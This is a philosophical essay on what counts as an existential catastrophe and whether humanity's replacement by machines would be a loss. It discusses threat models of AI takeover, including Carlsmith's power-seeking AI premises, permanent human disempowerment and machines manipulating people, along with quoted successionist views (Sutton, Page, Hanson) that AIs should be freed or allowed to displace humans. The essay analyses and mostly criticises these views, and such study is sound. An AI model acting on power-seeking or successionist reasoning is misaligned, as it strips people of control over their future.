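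Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe faces the problem of bad extinction. In one thought experiment, scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist. The upload makes many copies of itself, and they quickly build a superintelligent society that keeps the extremist's beliefs. This society kills every human, then settles the cosmos, develops marvellous technology and lives happily. Under Bostrom's definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has neither ended nor lost its potential. Torres thought this conclusion plainly wrong, and pointed out that Bostrom himself treats the extermination of humanity by its machines as an existential risk.

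Torres repairs the definition by specifying who suffers the catastrophe. An existential risk becomes a worldwide, terminal catastrophe that affects all later generations of "either our current population or any future population that we care about". Under this definition, the extremist's massacre is an existential catastrophe because it destroys us, but the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* is not, because we would be glad to have such descendants.

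Torres offered this definition only tentatively. It gives the intended answer in both cases, but it makes the verdict depend on who "we" are. Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, might care about the machines in D, and many other people would not. The verdict on D also depends on how humanity ended. If the machines killed everyone, the current population suffered a terminal catastrophe. If people chose to have fewer and fewer children over several centuries, everyone now alive could have lived a full life.

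One could also keep Bostrom's definition and accept that the extremist's copies committed the worst atrocity in history and caused human extinction, but might not have ruined the long-term future. This seems better for anyone who wants the term to measure the loss to the future, because "atrocity" and "extinction" already describe what happened to the victims. The definition is also less strange in Bostrom's 2013 wording, since a cosmos full of fanatics may not be a desirable development even if the fanatics enjoy it.

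Torres's complaint about the word "potential" is harder to answer. A transhumanist might measure potential by technology and growth, an anarcho-primitivist by how closely people live like hunter-gatherers, and others by something like Bhutan's gross national happiness. The anarcho-primitivist might find much to like in the reserve in C if the machines left its people alone to hunt. If the transhumanist disagreed, no fact about the reserve would settle the argument, because the two measure potential differently.

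### From extinction to lost value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves works through a series of definitions, looking for one that covers every case that worries people who study existential risks.

She first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults with this definition. Humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the definition must at least specify premature extinction. It also attaches too much importance to the species. In her view, humans are special among animals because of their high intelligence and high degree of sentience, the capacity for experience. If other beings with both properties replaced humans, whether they evolved or people built them, this would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an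 impartial point of view.

She therefore next considers defining an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this definition, E is an existential catastrophe but D is not. She allows an exception for machines without experience that go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives, though E as described contains no such beings.

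Greaves does not require this life to remain on Earth, because where it lives has no moral importance in itself. She also holds that the loss of all Earth-originating life would be no less of a catastrophe if a distant alien civilisation existed, because what matters is the absolute amount of value lost, not its share of all the value in the cosmos. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 units and an alien civilisation's is worth a million. Losing humanity's future would reduce the total value in the cosmos by only about 0.01%, but the loss would still be 100 units.

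The same reasoning applies to A. If machines add a million units of value to the world and humanity's future is still worth 100 units, the human part is a tiny share of the total, but nothing has been lost. A small human share can be evidence of a coming loss, for instance because people may lose control, but on this account it isn't itself a loss.

Extinction alone is too narrow a test. Greaves lists three disasters that leave survivors: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support. To include them, she considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity, broadly understood, died out painlessly today.

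On this definition, nobody can be sure a catastrophe has happened until much later. If people in B regained control after 900 years, the machine takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, even though everyone living before then may have had good reason to think it was. The definition can also apply to ordinary acts. If you help someone across the road, you may slightly change who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children may become a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call your help an existential catastrophe, though she doesn't consider this a decisive objection.

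She prefers to use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let v be the expected value of the future now, v_K its expected value if some event K happens, and v_X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Then K is an existential catastrophe if

v − v_K > α(v − v_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

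Suppose the future now has an expected value of 60 and immediate extinction would reduce it to zero. With α at 50%, an event is an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than 30. With α at 90%, it has to leave less than 6. A machine takeover that led to a future worth 20 would therefore be an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%. One that led to a future worth 150 would be a huge gain, which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe". D could in principle be one if there were enough machines and their lives were good enough.

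The formula works only if early extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some people deny that it would, for example because they see no loss in future people never existing, or because humans do so much harm to animals. If extinction would reduce value by only one unit, then with α at 50% any event that reduced it by more than half a unit would count as existential, so people who hold such views need a different benchmark.

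The formula also needs to define what counts as lowering expected value. In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith worries that receiving bad news might count. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than people had thought, the expected value of the future would drop, but the discovery wouldn't have destroyed anything. Greaves discusses a similar case, in which the public learns that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. She proposes asking what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence for. By that test, neither discovery is a catastrophe, because each only reveals something that was already true.

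Finally, Greaves examines definitions in terms of lost potential, including Bostrom's and Ord's. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, but people have a 99% chance of never getting it. B would be similar if its people had a 1% chance of regaining control. Even extinction might not destroy potential in this sense, because a random fluctuation of matter could in theory restore humanity.

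Ord suggests that "potential" might instead mean the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that this definition ignores some of the worst dangers, since a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because humanity isn't going to follow the best policy. She concludes that the only satisfactory meaning of "potential" is expected value, and that the term "expected value" is clearer. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent and takes "humanity" to mean all intelligent, sentient life that comes from Earth.

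### What ten billion comfortable people could lose

A rough calculation shows how B could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Suppose B lasts a billion years with a constant population of ten billion, and each person lives for a century. B would then contain 10¹⁷ human lives, all of them good. If people had kept control, they might have settled a million other planets just as densely for just as long, and that future would contain about 10²³ lives.

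Settling so many planets may be very unlikely. But even if people in control had only a one in a thousand chance of doing it, and would otherwise have stayed on Earth, the expected number of lives would be about 10²⁰. Under B, 99.9% of those expected lives would be lost. If the chance were one in a million, half of the expected lives would still be lost.

These figures depend on the assumptions that the machines never let people leave Earth and experience nothing themselves. They also depend on the total view, on which twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. Someone who thinks that one flourishing planet is nearly as good as a million would conclude that little is lost in B. And if the machines in B are conscious and live good lives on all those planets, nothing may be lost even on the total view.

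C fares only slightly worse than B in this calculation. Over a billion years, its population of ten thousand would add up to 10¹¹ lives, a millionth as many as in B, but both numbers are tiny compared with 10²⁰. Almost everyone would much rather live in B, and a government choosing between them should care about the difference, even though the label "existential catastrophe" is too coarse to capture it.

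### Whether disempowerment qualifies

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the step from disempowerment to catastrophe as a separate premise, the last of six. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the previous ones were true. The premises are that by 2070 it will be possible to build AI that plans and understands how to gain power (65%); people will have strong incentives to build it (80%); making it safe will be much harder than making it merely look safe enough to use (40%); some of it will seek power in harmful ways (65%); this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%); and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

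Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4%, his estimate for permanent disempowerment by this route. Multiplying by 95% for the last premise gives 5.1% for existential catastrophe. Someone who agreed with him on the first five but gave the last 50% would get 2.7%. Carlsmith admitted he hadn't thought very much about the 95%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

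He defines an existential catastrophe much as Greaves does, as something that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Disempowerment would therefore be much less bad if the machines went on to create a good future, and he considers several reasons to think they might.

One possibility is that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to want the same things because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a machine programmed to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and wouldn't discover that it ought to win. Intelligent beings might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but this is little reassurance when one side is far more powerful, and intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. Or the machines might be conscious and happy, or share some human values.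 He mentions these possibilities without analysing them, so his 95% is a judgement that they are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, not an argument that they can't.

The premise covers only unintentional disempowerment. Carlsmith doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule the machines they build, and he thinks that sharing power with conscious, cooperative machines may ultimately be the right path. But he wants people to choose it deliberately, understanding what they are doing. His argument therefore doesn't cover a version of B that people chose after long reflection. That version could still be an existential catastrophe if they chose badly, but their reflection would be some reason to expect a better result.

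In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes Carlsmith's earlier premises but also mentions three ways to reject the last one. One might hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. He presents these as reasons to think "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. But Carlsmith's premise is about disempowerment, and people still exist in B. They may want their power back, so doubts about the value of creating new people don't show that they have lost nothing.

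It also matters what people have lost the power to do. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses. In domination, machines hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

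People in B are disenfranchised but probably not incapacitated, since they live well. Whether they are dominated depends on whether the machines' power is legitimate. People in C are disenfranchised and, unless they agreed to the arrangement, also dominated. Bales leaves open how bad each loss is, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. Disenfranchisement matters most of the three for the long-term future, because it determines who decides what happens to the other planets, though incapacitation would be worse for most of the people living through it.

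*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts three outcomes as existential: biological extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. A less severe outcome doesn't automatically imply a more severe one. A disaster could destroy the world's governments and industries without killing everyone, and humans could be numerous and prosperous but permanently powerless. A collapse must be irreversible to count, and a failure to recover within a few centuries doesn't prove that it is.

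The three can overlap, so it is wrong to add up their probabilities. If the chance of extinction is 5% and the chance of permanent loss of influence, including through extinction, is 10%, the chance of at least one is 10%, not 15%.

This scheme is easier to apply than Greaves's, because an observer can look for survivors, working institutions and human influence without first deciding what the future is worth. But it settles the question that Bostrom, Ord and Greaves leave open by assuming that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and so it classes biological extinction as existential. In D, successors could preserve those prospects. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, who proposed the scheme, acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could do this would have to revise the classification.

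### Verdicts, and a common misreading

The table is based on the assumptions that every arrangement is permanent, that a future has value only if somebody experiences it, and that the machines in D and the uploads in F are conscious and create as much value as humans would have. In B and C, "waste the future" means that the machines neither create much value themselves nor let people do so.

| What counts as an existential catastrophe | A | B | C | D | E | F |
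|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction of the human species | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes, unless uploads count |
| Early extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Early end of Earth's intelligent life, or drastic loss of its potential | no | if machines waste the future | if machines waste the future | no | yes | no |
| Lost potential of humanity, including new moral agents | no | if machines waste the future | if machines waste the future | no | probably | no |
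| Terminal catastrophe for present people or successors we care about | no | no, while people live well | depends on what happened to everyone else | depends on how humans ended and whom we care about | yes | no, if we care about uploads |
| Loss of most of the future's value, in fact or in expectation | no | if machines waste the future | if machines waste the future | no | yes | no |
| A much worse best possible future | no | no | no | no | no | no |
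| Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | no | yes | yes | yes, unless successors count | yes | yes, unless uploads count and keep control |

Carlsmith's definition gives the same results as the row on lost value, except that his argument covers only disempowerment that nobody intended. Even E passes in the row on the best possible future, which shows why Greaves rejects that reading of "potential". The verdicts on D and F depend heavily on the assumption that their inhabitants use the future well. If the machines in D lived good lives on one planet and left the rest of the universe empty forever, D could be an existential catastrophe for the same reason as B.

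People often read "existential risk" as "the risk that humans die out", and specialists have encouraged this. The website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, was quoted by Torres in 2015 as describing an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". The misreading matters with advanced machines because the two ideas then cover different futures. If an existential catastrophe means extinction, B cannot be one, because everyone is alive, and D must be one, because nobody is. On the definitions based on value, B may be a catastrophe and D may not be.

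This matters a lot for the forecaster who gave A a 40% chance, B 30%, C 5%, D 5%, E 10% and F 10%. If uploads don't count as human, her probability of extinction is 25%, from D, E and F. If she believes that the machines in B and C would waste the future and the inhabitants of D and F would use it well, her probability of existential catastrophe is 45%, from B, C and E, so only E counts towards both totals.

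Suppose governments could sign a treaty giving machines permanent control in return for a perfectly reliable promise to keep everybody alive and comfortable. The treaty would turn D, E and F into B and leave the chances of A and C unchanged. If "existential risk" meant extinction, the treaty would cut the risk from 25% to zero, but by the forecaster's own estimates it would raise the risk from 45% to 60%.

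## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Some people would welcome D, in which conscious machines carry on after humans have gone. Others think it would be a terrible loss even if the machines were happier and wiser than we are. Most of the disagreement is about four questions.

- Did anyone kill or coerce the last humans?
- Are the machines conscious?
- Are the machines' lives and aims good?
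- Is anything lost even if they are?

It helps to ask first whether people were killed, then whether the machines that replaced them can feel anything, and then whether those machines have good lives. The killing comes first because a massacre is wrong whatever the killers do afterwards. Feeling comes before good lives because machines that feel nothing can't have them.

Journalists have begun to call people who want AI to inherit the world "AI successionists". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should hand the flame to AI if AI could carry it much further. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and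 xAI. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he could accept human extinction because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs, which learn from human text.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum. Some successionists oppose harming people but are open to AI replacing them, while others worship AI. Way of the Future, a short-lived religion that began in 2015, had an AI god.

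Samuel writes that most people are "definitely not okay" with replacement. She is probably right, but this is her own judgement, not a poll result. A 2023 survey that Torres cites in Truthdig found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. This doesn't show what they think of succession, since someone who fears that AI will kill people might not mind a successor that arrived peacefully.

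### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can build creatures with much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

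1. We will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity to fall in love.
2. These minds could have far better lives than ours. Evolution favoured survival over happiness, so it left us with ageing, cruelty and desires we can't fulfil, but designers could leave these out.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
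4. Present people could make the change at little cost to themselves.
5. When we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
6. Humans have no special value that would justify keeping the species going anyway.

Shiller calls the duty to benefit future generations the Future Beneficence Principle, and he defends it by starting from a duty not to harm them. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in the ruined climate would not have existed without our policy. If their lives were still worth living, it would be hard to say that the policy had made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Anyone who still thinks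 the policy is wrong must believe that we should avoid creating a worse-off population when we could create a better-off one instead.

Shiller then argues that this commits us to more than avoiding harm. A choice that determines who will exist can't make a particular future person better or worse off, only bring about one population or another, so he sees no clear line between refusing to make the future worse and agreeing to improve it. He adds that nearly every policy with large long-term effects does some harm. If only the harms counted, we might have to reject even policies that did far more good than harm.

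Although he calls for extinction, he concludes only that replacement would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He thinks it may not be an obligation, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humans with machines. Some people think imperfection gives life depth, since an achievement means little without a chance of failure. Shiller replies that designers could give machines whatever obstacles are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He thinks it would be easier to start over than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and even a perfected human would need farmland. Still others value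 humans for adding to the world's diversity. He answers that machines could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

By conceding that a few small human communities could remain, Shiller allows for a future that is closer to C than to D, and so isn't extinction. His premise about resources also looks weaker if machines can live in space. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine civilisation that spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to humans and give up almost nothing. Humans would be in the way only if the machines had to stay on Earth or wanted all the solar system's matter and energy.

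Shiller recognises that some readers will take his conclusion as proof that one of his premises is false. He says they should reject at least one premise. His critics disagree about which one to reject.

### Whether anyone killed or coerced the humans

On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for some particular person. Killing everyone alive is therefore about as bad as an act can be, because it takes away billions of people's remaining years. But humanity could also die out voluntarily. If every generation had half as many children as the one before, ten billion people would dwindle to one in about a thousand years, and everyone could live a full life. The people who would otherwise have been born never exist, so their absence isn't bad for anyone.

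The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised the idea behind this view by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Someone who agrees will reject Shiller's principle of benefiting future generations when the benefit consists of creating happier beings. They will see little wrong with voluntary extinction but also no reason to bring it about, because happy machines that are never built miss nothing, just like people who are never born. Shiller considers it extreme to hold that we owe little to future generations, and most person-affecting philosophers accept at least that it would be wrong to create miserable people.

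On the total view, by contrast, a peaceful end could still be a disaster. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that it would be the greatest of conceivable crimes for everyone to refuse to have children. But his reason was the loss of future happiness, so his objection would not apply if machines supplied as much happiness as humans would have.

Torres's history *Human Extinction* separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres leans towards the view that the badness lies in the process, but has some sympathy for the idea that the world would be poorer without us. This helps to explain why Torres objects so strongly to many successionists. In Truthdig, Torres notes that most pessimists and environmentalists who want humanity to die out insist that it must be voluntary. People who want to build superintelligent machines as fast as possible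 and accept whatever follows set no such condition. Google co-founder Larry Page has argued that if we let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". This doesn't address the lack of consent from people who don't want the machines to take over.

Shiller would presumably agree, because he excludes force. But it's hard to see how everyone could consent to extinction. If one person in ten thousand refused, a world of ten billion would still contain a million people who wanted children. If their community doubled every 20 years, as the Amish in North America have roughly done, it would reach ten billion in under 270 years. Some humans would therefore probably remain after a replacement without coercion, and a version of D in which the last human was willing would be very unlikely.

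Coercion needn't involve violence. If machines bid up the price of land until few people could afford children, the population might shrink without any law or weapon. If machines wrote nearly everything people read, they could also persuade a generation that having children was selfish. In both cases people would be choosing, but only among options the machines had arranged. Someone judging D would need to know why the human birth rate fell, as well as whether anyone died early.

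### Whether the machines are conscious

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with technological marvels and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with nobody to enjoy them. He calls it a "Disneyland without children". E is such a place. Its machines may prove theorems and cover the planet with beautiful buildings, but no one sees the buildings or enjoys the proofs.

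Bostrom also describes how competition could produce this society without anyone wanting it. Suppose an economy begins with uploads, which are conscious because they copy the whole brain. A company might find it could do the uploads' work more cheaply with separate programs for planning, calculation and negotiation. If consciousness depended on having a complete mind, companies would gradually remove it from the economy while output kept rising. D could turn into E this way long after the last human had died, and the machines might not detect the change.

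Shiller offers only a brief case for machine consciousness. He argues that neurons control our actions and artificial neurons can increasingly do the same jobs, so the right arrangement of artificial neurons should be able to act as a person does. We believe that other animals have experiences because they behave somewhat like us for similar reasons, and he thinks the same reasoning would apply to such a machine. But an AI that has learned from human writing can describe joy or heartbreak whether or not it feels anything, so its statements about itself are poor evidence. Its structure might be better evidence, but scientists don't agree on which structures produce consciousness.

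Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether machines are conscious. But he warns that this doubt is a precarious reason for rejecting his conclusion, because it doesn't address the moral question. A critic who relies on it alone would have to accept replacement if the science improved enough to resolve that doubt.

Expected value offers one way to make a decision under this uncertainty. Suppose that a human future is worth 1 unit. Machines that replaced humans would create 10 units if they were conscious and none if they weren't. If p is the probability that they are conscious, replacement has an expected value of

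p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p.

On an impartial view, replacement is worth as much as the human future when 10p = 1, or p = 10%. It would be worth twice as much as the human future (2 units) if the probability were 20%, and half as much if it were 5%.

The break-even point in the table is sensitive to the assumptions. In the third row, a quarter of the futures with conscious machines are worth −10 because the machines suffer. In the last row, a cautious decision-maker counts only the square root of the value, so 10 units count as about 3.2.

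| Assumption | Break-even probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Conscious machines create 10 times the human value | 10% |
| Conscious machines create 100 times the human value | 1% |
| 10 times, but in a quarter of the conscious cases they suffer as much as they would otherwise flourish | 20% |
| 10 times, with a cautious decision-maker | about 32% |

Many people would refuse the gamble at 10%, and even at 20%, partly because it can be made only once. If a thousand planets each had a 20% chance of success, about 200 would succeed, and the average result would be close to 2 units per planet. But with only one planet, there is an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

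No one knows how to measure the 10% either, because it expresses somebody's confidence in a theory of consciousness and can't be calculated like the chance of drawing a marked card. The argument also requires a smaller chance of consciousness as the promised value grows. If machines could create a billion times the human value, a one in a billion chance would be enough to break even. Most people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with the method, although philosophers don't agree on how to fix it.

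Waiting may be a better option than either choice. Suppose that a century of research could show for certain whether machines were conscious. If people waited and then replaced themselves only with conscious machines, the expected value at 10% would be

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units,

compared with 1 unit for replacing humanity immediately. A century would cost very little out of a future that might last millions of years. This defeats the case for haste but not the case for replacement, and it works only if research can make some progress on the question.

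People can also refuse this bet for reasons other than caution. Those who would lose their world aren't the ones who would gain, and a small group of engineers has no obvious right to place the bet for everyone. Some would refuse even with a 100% chance of success, because they don't accept that ten units of machine happiness can make up for the end of humanity. They reject Shiller's claim that humans have no irreplaceable value, so better evidence about consciousness wouldn't change their minds.

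### Whether the machines' lives and aims are good

Conscious machines could be miserable. *Sims and Vulnerability* cites the philosophers Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl, who worry that researchers might accidentally create artificial suffering on an enormous scale. An engineering mistake could cause the suffering, and researchers who couldn't tell which systems were conscious wouldn't know to stop it. Metzinger wants to ban all research aimed at artificial consciousness, while Basl prefers more modest precautions.

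These worries count against Shiller's assumption that it would be comparatively easy to build minds without our vices and miseries. He is right that designers needn't copy ageing or cruelty, but they may design for profit rather than happiness. A company that wanted tireless workers might build machines that felt anxious whenever they stopped working. Happiness wouldn't be enough either, because a society can be happy while pursuing terrible aims, as Torres's case of the extremist's happy copies suggests.

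Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by reward), is more confident about what will follow us. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he suggests that AI may be a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that people who see it this way should welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Torres quotes him in Truthdig as saying that machines might "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist.

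In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so no one can decide against it; researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

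Even if replacement by machines were inevitable, that would not be a reason to welcome it. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that gives nobody a reason to die this year or to be proud of dying. Replacement also may not be inevitable. Governments have cooperated to restrict some dangerous technologies without anyone speaking for humanity, and the more intelligent party does not always hold the power. An heir can be less intelligent than a fund manager and still control the money. If enough people believed that resistance was useless, they could make replacement more likely by not resisting.

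Sutton's moral argument is stronger. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he holds that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and he warns against restraining them to an inferior status. This deserves to be taken seriously if the machines are conscious and want to be free. But it is an argument for giving them rights, which people could do without being replaced. Sutton also wants decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear, and cooperation would seem to require that both humans and machines exist.

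Hanson gives a different reason for accepting machines that don't share our values. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Future AIs don't exist yet, so he thinks we should see them as descendants. He means this literally, since in the general theory of natural selection a thing's descendants are the later things it causes that share its tendencies, including its tendency to cause more of the same. Both DNA and culture can pass on such tendencies.

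By this definition, a novel can be its author's descendant, especially if it leads others to write similar books. Pebbles set moving by a kick also technically count as the kicker's descendants, though they soon stop and share few features with the kicker. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well because they are already absorbing nearly everything they can from our culture.

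Hanson argues for tolerating different values by comparing machines with human children. Values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and people in the distant past might find ours appalling. If human descendants would drift as far from us as machines, it seems arbitrary to fear only the machines. The subtitle of *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) states his conclusion that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he asks how sure anyone can be that human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations.

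Readers of Hanson's post on descendants objected that he had stretched the word, which most biologists use to mean offspring, or the offspring of offspring. They also pointed out that his definition, even if correct, doesn't explain why anyone should care about artificial descendants. People love their grandchildren, but rarely because they count as descendants under the theory of natural selection. One reader added that machines would think so differently from us that they "might as well be alien invaders".

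In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are prejudiced, and finds that it depends on a factual question. These people think that future AIs are more likely than future humans to murder everyone, or to want things that would leave the future almost worthless. If they are right, they have a good reason to fear AIs more than future humans, but if they are wrong, their greater fear of AIs may be mere favouritism.

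They may be right, because each generation of humans starts with much the same brain, so love of children, friendship and a dislike of pain tend to return however much customs change. Machines have no such common starting point unless someone builds one in. Sutton's own views further weaken the comparison with children. He predicts that future AI will learn from its own experience rather than from human data, and he told Patel that today's language models merely mimic people. If he is right, the machines that succeed us may inherit much less of our culture than Hanson hopes.

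Even if human values drifted as far from today's as machines' values might, that wouldn't be a reason to stop worrying about machines. Someone who expected our great-grandchildren to create a worthless world could conclude that we should worry about both them and the machines. Parents accept that their children will disagree with them, but they also spend years teaching them not to hurt people.

### What could be lost even if the machines flourish

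Suppose that nobody harmed the last humans, and that the machines are conscious, happy and kind. Greaves thinks replacement needn't be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient, and might find nothing to regret in this case from an impartial point of view. Bernard Williams, Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler each give a reason to think something could still be missing.

Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, answers the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice. The charge seems to depend on a point of view outside humanity from which every species looks equal, and Williams denies that there is one. He argues that the universe doesn't care about anybody, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, and our concern for one another isn't a mistake about how much we matter to it.

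Williams thinks this makes favouring humans unlike racism. A racist who has to explain why skin colour matters usually falls back on false claims about intelligence or character. Someone who helps a stranger "because she's a human being" doesn't need to add that humans are especially clever. To test this, he imagines aliens who are wise, fair and benevolent, and who understand that things will never improve in our part of the universe until they remove us. He thinks the question would then be whose side you were on, and that there would be something badly wrong with a human who accepted the aliens' reasoning and helped them.

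Shiller's machines resemble these aliens, except that we would build them and nobody would remove us by force. Williams would presumably reject Shiller's premise that humans have no special value, or deny that the value has to be visible from outside. Shiller regards attachment to one's species as the same kind of bias as favouring one's own sex or race. Page similarly called Musk a "speciesist" for opposing him. The disagreement is over whether humanity is more like a race or a family, and the alien case won't persuade anyone who already thinks the aliens are right.

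Loyalty may entitle us to refuse to step aside for machines, as it entitles parents to feed their own child before a stranger's, but it doesn't entitle us to torture conscious machines or deny that their happiness has value. Samuel argues in Vox that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to sacrifice people for the sake of the cosmos, but by the same reasoning the machines in D can be valuable to themselves too.

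In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He thinks its special features include complex language, reason, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. In his view, we should respond to such value by cherishing and protecting it, but we need not create as much of it as possible. Someone who loves a painting, for example, wants to preserve it, and two better paintings wouldn't make up for its loss.

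Frick thinks we have a reason to keep humanity going that isn't a reason to make it more numerous. This separates him from the total view, since if only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived at once and then died out or the same number lived in successive generations over a much longer time. Frick would therefore deny Shiller's premise that better lives can make up for the loss of humanity. He adds the condition that humanity should survive in a flourishing state rather than a grim one.

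Finneron-Burns finds it ambiguous whether the final value belongs to individual humans or to humanity as a continuing whole. If it belongs to individuals, we could cherish everyone alive and still let the species end, since cherishing something doesn't require creating more of it. If it belongs to the whole, we need an account of what keeps that whole in existence. Machines could in principle have all the capacities on Frick's list. Frick also describes a world in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed, and says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost there. In this sense, machines that remembered Homer and Darwin might continue humanity better than people who had forgotten everything.

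She avoids this result by making human bodies part of the definition, and she concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. That is hard to accept as a complete verdict on D, because a planet full of happy, curious beings seems better than a dead one, even to someone who mourns the humans. It is easier to accept if she means only that the machines' success would not reduce the particular loss of humanity.

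In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler considers how the prospect of humanity's end would affect people who are still alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live normal lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile and nobody dies early. He thinks that many people in either world would lose interest in much of what they now do. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer, and even music or scholarship might seem empty. We already know that everyone now alive will die, yet this doesn't make us lose interest in our activities. Scheffler infers that the survival of people we will never meet matters to us more than we realise.

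The infertile world closely resembles the gentle extinction that Shiller recommends. If Scheffler is right about how its people would feel, Shiller is wrong to assume that replacement would do little harm to present people. Shiller replies that the last generation would have its artificial progeny for company and needn't feel despair or loneliness. The philosopher John Danaher similarly uses Scheffler's idea to support building machines, arguing in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful by continuing human-like lives after we die.

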